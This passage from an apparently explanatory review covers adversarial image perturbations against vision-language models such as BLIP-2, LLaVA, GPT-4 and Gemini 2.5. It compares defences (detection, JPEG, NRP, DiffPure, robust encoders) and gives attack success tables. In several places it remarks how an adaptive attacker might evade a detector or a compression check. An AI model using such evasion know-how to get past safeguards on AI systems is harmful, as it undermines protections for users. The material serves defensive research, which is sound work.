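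PIP did better on images from Attack-Bard, an earlier attack computed without access to the victim model. It detected 98 to 100 percent of them on four versions of InstructBLIP, with false-alarm rates of 4 to 11 percent. A simple decision tree that used only two of the 1,024 numbers still detected 90 percent of attacks, though with 15 percent false alarms. If detection depends mostly on so few numbers, an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to evade it by keeping them within their normal range.

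### Cleaning the image

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before the model processes the image. Cao and colleagues tested four ways of doing this:

- **Bit-depth reduction** rounds pixel values to fewer levels.
- **JPEG compression** discards fine detail.
- **NRP** (Neural Representation Purifier) passes the image through a network trained to remove perturbations.
- **DiffPure** rebuilds the image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

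Each cell in the table gives ASR followed by CleanACC for IPGA-R, in percent.

| Model | No defence | Bit depth | JPEG | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.29 / 85.16 | 81.88 / 86.20 | 22.16 / 65.07 | 15.77 / 92.58 | 6.85 / 91.46 |
| InstructBLIP | 85.82 / 86.01 | 84.04 / 89.01 | 21.03 / 93.52 | 16.50 / 94.46 | 6.10 / 91.08 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.85 / 74.18 | 64.41 / 75.12 | 17.93 / 68.64 | 14.93 / 77.00 | 10.42 / 75.49 |
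| LLaVA | 65.45 / 76.71 | 54.18 / 78.40 | 13.71 / 83.38 | 9.95 / 82.44 | 5.82 / 81.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52.39 / 83.44 | 40.38 / 85.63 | 9.67 / 90.42 | 8.73 / 89.01 | 6.57 / 89.39 |

Bit-depth reduction does little, probably because rounding preserves much of the perturbation on average. With 16 levels spaced 17 apart, adding 8 to a pixel value moves it to the next level in about 8 of 17 cases and has no effect in the rest, so the average change is still 8.

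DiffPure stops nearly all the attacks. Part of the remaining attack success rate (ASR) may be chance, since a model given an image that has lost some detail will sometimes guess the attacker's answer. On LLaVA-NeXT, the remaining ASR is 6.57 percent for IPGA-R and 5.63 percent for Chain of Attack, a gap of less than one standard error.

NRP and DiffPure also repair much of the collateral damage. On BLIP-2, NRP raised the CleanACC of Chain of Attack from 60.94 to 89.95 percent. Removing the perturbation recovered 29 of the 39 points lost, so the perturbation must have caused most of the loss.

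On BLIP-2, JPEG compression cuts the ASR of IPGA-R to 22.16 percent but also lowers CleanACC by 20 points. After compression, CleanACC is between 63.9 and 65.1 percent for MF-ii, Chain of Attack and IPGA-R, compared with 60.9 to 85.2 percent without a defence. This narrow range suggests that compression caused most of the loss. InstructBLIP has the same type of vision encoder but scored above 92 percent with the same defence, so the encoder alone can't explain the loss.

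Cao and colleagues don't report results for clean images that went through the same defences, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the attack and how much from the defence. The attack would account for about 5 points of IPGA-R's 35-point loss if compressed clean images scored 70 percent on BLIP-2, and about 30 points if they scored 95 percent. After DiffPure, CleanACC on each model differs by at most about one point across the three attacks, which suggests the remaining errors mostly come from the defence or from the model's own instability.

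### Asking the same question twice

These results also suggest a check that works against precise attacks. The defender asks the user's question about both the received image and a compressed copy, and raises an alarm if the answers differ. On BLIP-2, IPGA-R produced the attacker's answer on 83.29 percent of images without a defence and 22.16 percent after JPEG compression. If both tests used the same attacked images, the answer changed on at least 61 percent of all images, or at least 73 percent of those where the attack had succeeded. Across the five models, this minimum share of successful attacks ranges from 73 to 82 percent.

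The check's false-alarm rate is unknown. Harmless edits changed 4 to 9 percent of answers in tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues, but compression may change many more on BLIP-2. An attacker who expects the check could also include compression in the optimisation, so that the model still gives the attacker's answer after the image is compressed.

Random noise could replace compression. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) showed that when LLaVA uses the standard CLIP encoder, added noise moves the visual features of attacked images much further than those of clean ones. The noise also undid part of the attack, raising the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71. They tested noise only as a defence, not as a detector. The defence still helped when the attacker anticipated noise and averaged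 over many noisy copies, but they don't claim it would stop an attacker who fully adapts to it.

### Results on commercial models

Cao and colleagues also tested the attacks on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, using 500 images from GQA. The results are in percent.

| Model and measure | MF-it | MF-ii | Chain of Attack | IPGA | IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: ASR | 10.4 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
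| GPT-4: CleanACC | 93.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.5: ASR | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5: CleanACC | 89.6 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 92.6 |

Most of the attacks failed, and a perturbation that barely affects a model also leaves unrelated answers intact, so the high CleanACC doesn't show that the attacks are precise.

The important number is how many unrelated answers survived when the attack worked, but the averages don't show it. On GPT-4, IPGA-R succeeded on 83 images and spoiled the unrelated answer on 34. Depending on how many of those 34 were among the 83, the attack could have done measured collateral damage in anywhere from 0 to 41 percent of its successes. For MF-ii, with 40 successes and 33 spoiled answers, the share could be as high as 83 percent. There was also no noise control, so some of the errors may not be due to the attack.

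The penalty in IPGA-R made little difference to CleanACC here. IPGA-R preserved three more unrelated answers than IPGA on GPT-4 and six more on Gemini 2.5, where it also reached the target on 12 fewer images. On GPT-4, IPGA-R's attack success rate was more than four standard errors above MF-ii's, which is unlikely to be chance, but on Gemini 2.5 it was only 1.2 standard errors above MF-it's.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, so these rates are weak evidence of how current systems would respond. The MedFocusLeak tests included a newer model, GPT-5, but they used twice the budget and a score that doesn't cover unrelated content.

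### Robustly trained encoders

Developers can make the vision encoder itself harder to attack instead of cleaning each image. In adversarial training, they compute attacks during training and teach the model to process the attacked images correctly. Earlier defences such as FARE fine-tune CLIP this way but keep its features close to the originals, so that the encoder still works with existing VLMs. Malik and colleagues instead trained LLaVA to work with an encoder that had already been adversarially trained on image-caption pairs from the web. In a second version, they also trained the projector and the language model on attacked images.

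One test ran targeted attacks on 25 COCO photographs, with three target captions each. The attacker had full access to the model and ran 10,000 steps at perturbation budgets of 4 and 8. With the standard CLIP encoder, success rates approached 100 percent. FARE gave partial protection at a budget of 4, but most attacks succeeded at 8. Both new versions suppressed the attacks while keeping their captions accurate. The test is small, though. Even if none of the 75 attacks on a model had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 4 percent, or higher if results for the same photograph are correlated.

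These attacks are global because each target is a caption for the whole image. Malik and colleagues measured attack success rate (ASR) and CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Neither measure isolates damage to unrelated content. CIDEr falls when a caption leaves out original content, but also when the attacker's content replaces it.

The untargeted tests provide indirect evidence about collateral damage. At a perturbation budget of 8, the strongest attack reduced the standard model's average accuracy on four sets of questions from 54.6 percent to zero. The version with adversarial training throughout fell from 49.4 to 30.2 percent. If an attack aimed directly at an answer can't spoil it, a perturbation of the same size aimed at another object probably won't either. Robust training should therefore reduce collateral damage as well as targeted success,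 though it also lowers accuracy on clean images by about five points.

This result depends on the robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with the standard encoder, accuracy on clean images fell to 36.5 percent, and the strongest attack still reduced accuracy to zero. A robust encoder also removes the signal that a noise check would use. In the version with adversarial training throughout, the features of attacked images already had a similarity of about 0.95 to those of clean images, and adding noise hardly changed that similarity.
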